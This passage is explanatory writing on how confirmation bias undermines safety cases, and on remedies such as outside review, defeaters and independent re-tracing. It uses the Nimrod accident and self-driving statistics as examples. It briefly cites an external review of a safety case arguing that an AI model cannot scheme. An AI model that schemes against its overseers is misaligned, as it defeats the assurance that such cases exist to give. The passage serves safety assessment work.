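Critics, including Leveson, argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may explain away the rest. The official review of a 2006 accident supports this criticism. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, and that most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

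Bias in a team's initial confidence would also undermine the statistics. Suppose a team is 90% confident that its car meets the goal in Zhao and colleagues' example, but an impartial reading of the evidence would justify only 50%. After 69 million fatality-free miles, the team would report 95% confidence, but the impartial figure would be 68%. The driving data would be the same either way, so the team couldn't use them to detect the mistake.

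*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) lists bias, conflicts of interest and obsolete habits as threats to a safety case's objectivity. Outside reviewers can help with these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers found that the top-level claim of an AI model's safety case was about avoiding "severe harm", which the safety case never defined. They had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. People who had worked on the case for months may have left the term undefined because they already knew what they meant by it.

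Defeaters are another remedy for bias, especially if somebody outside the team has the job of finding them. Upward tracing also helps because the events come from the road, so the team can't choose only the flattering ones. But the team still decides which events to close as harmless, and bias can return at that step. A company could give an independent group a random sample of closed events, without the original conclusions, and ask it to trace them again. If the group reopened 5 out of 100, the company would have reason to suspect that about 5% of its other closed events also needed another look.
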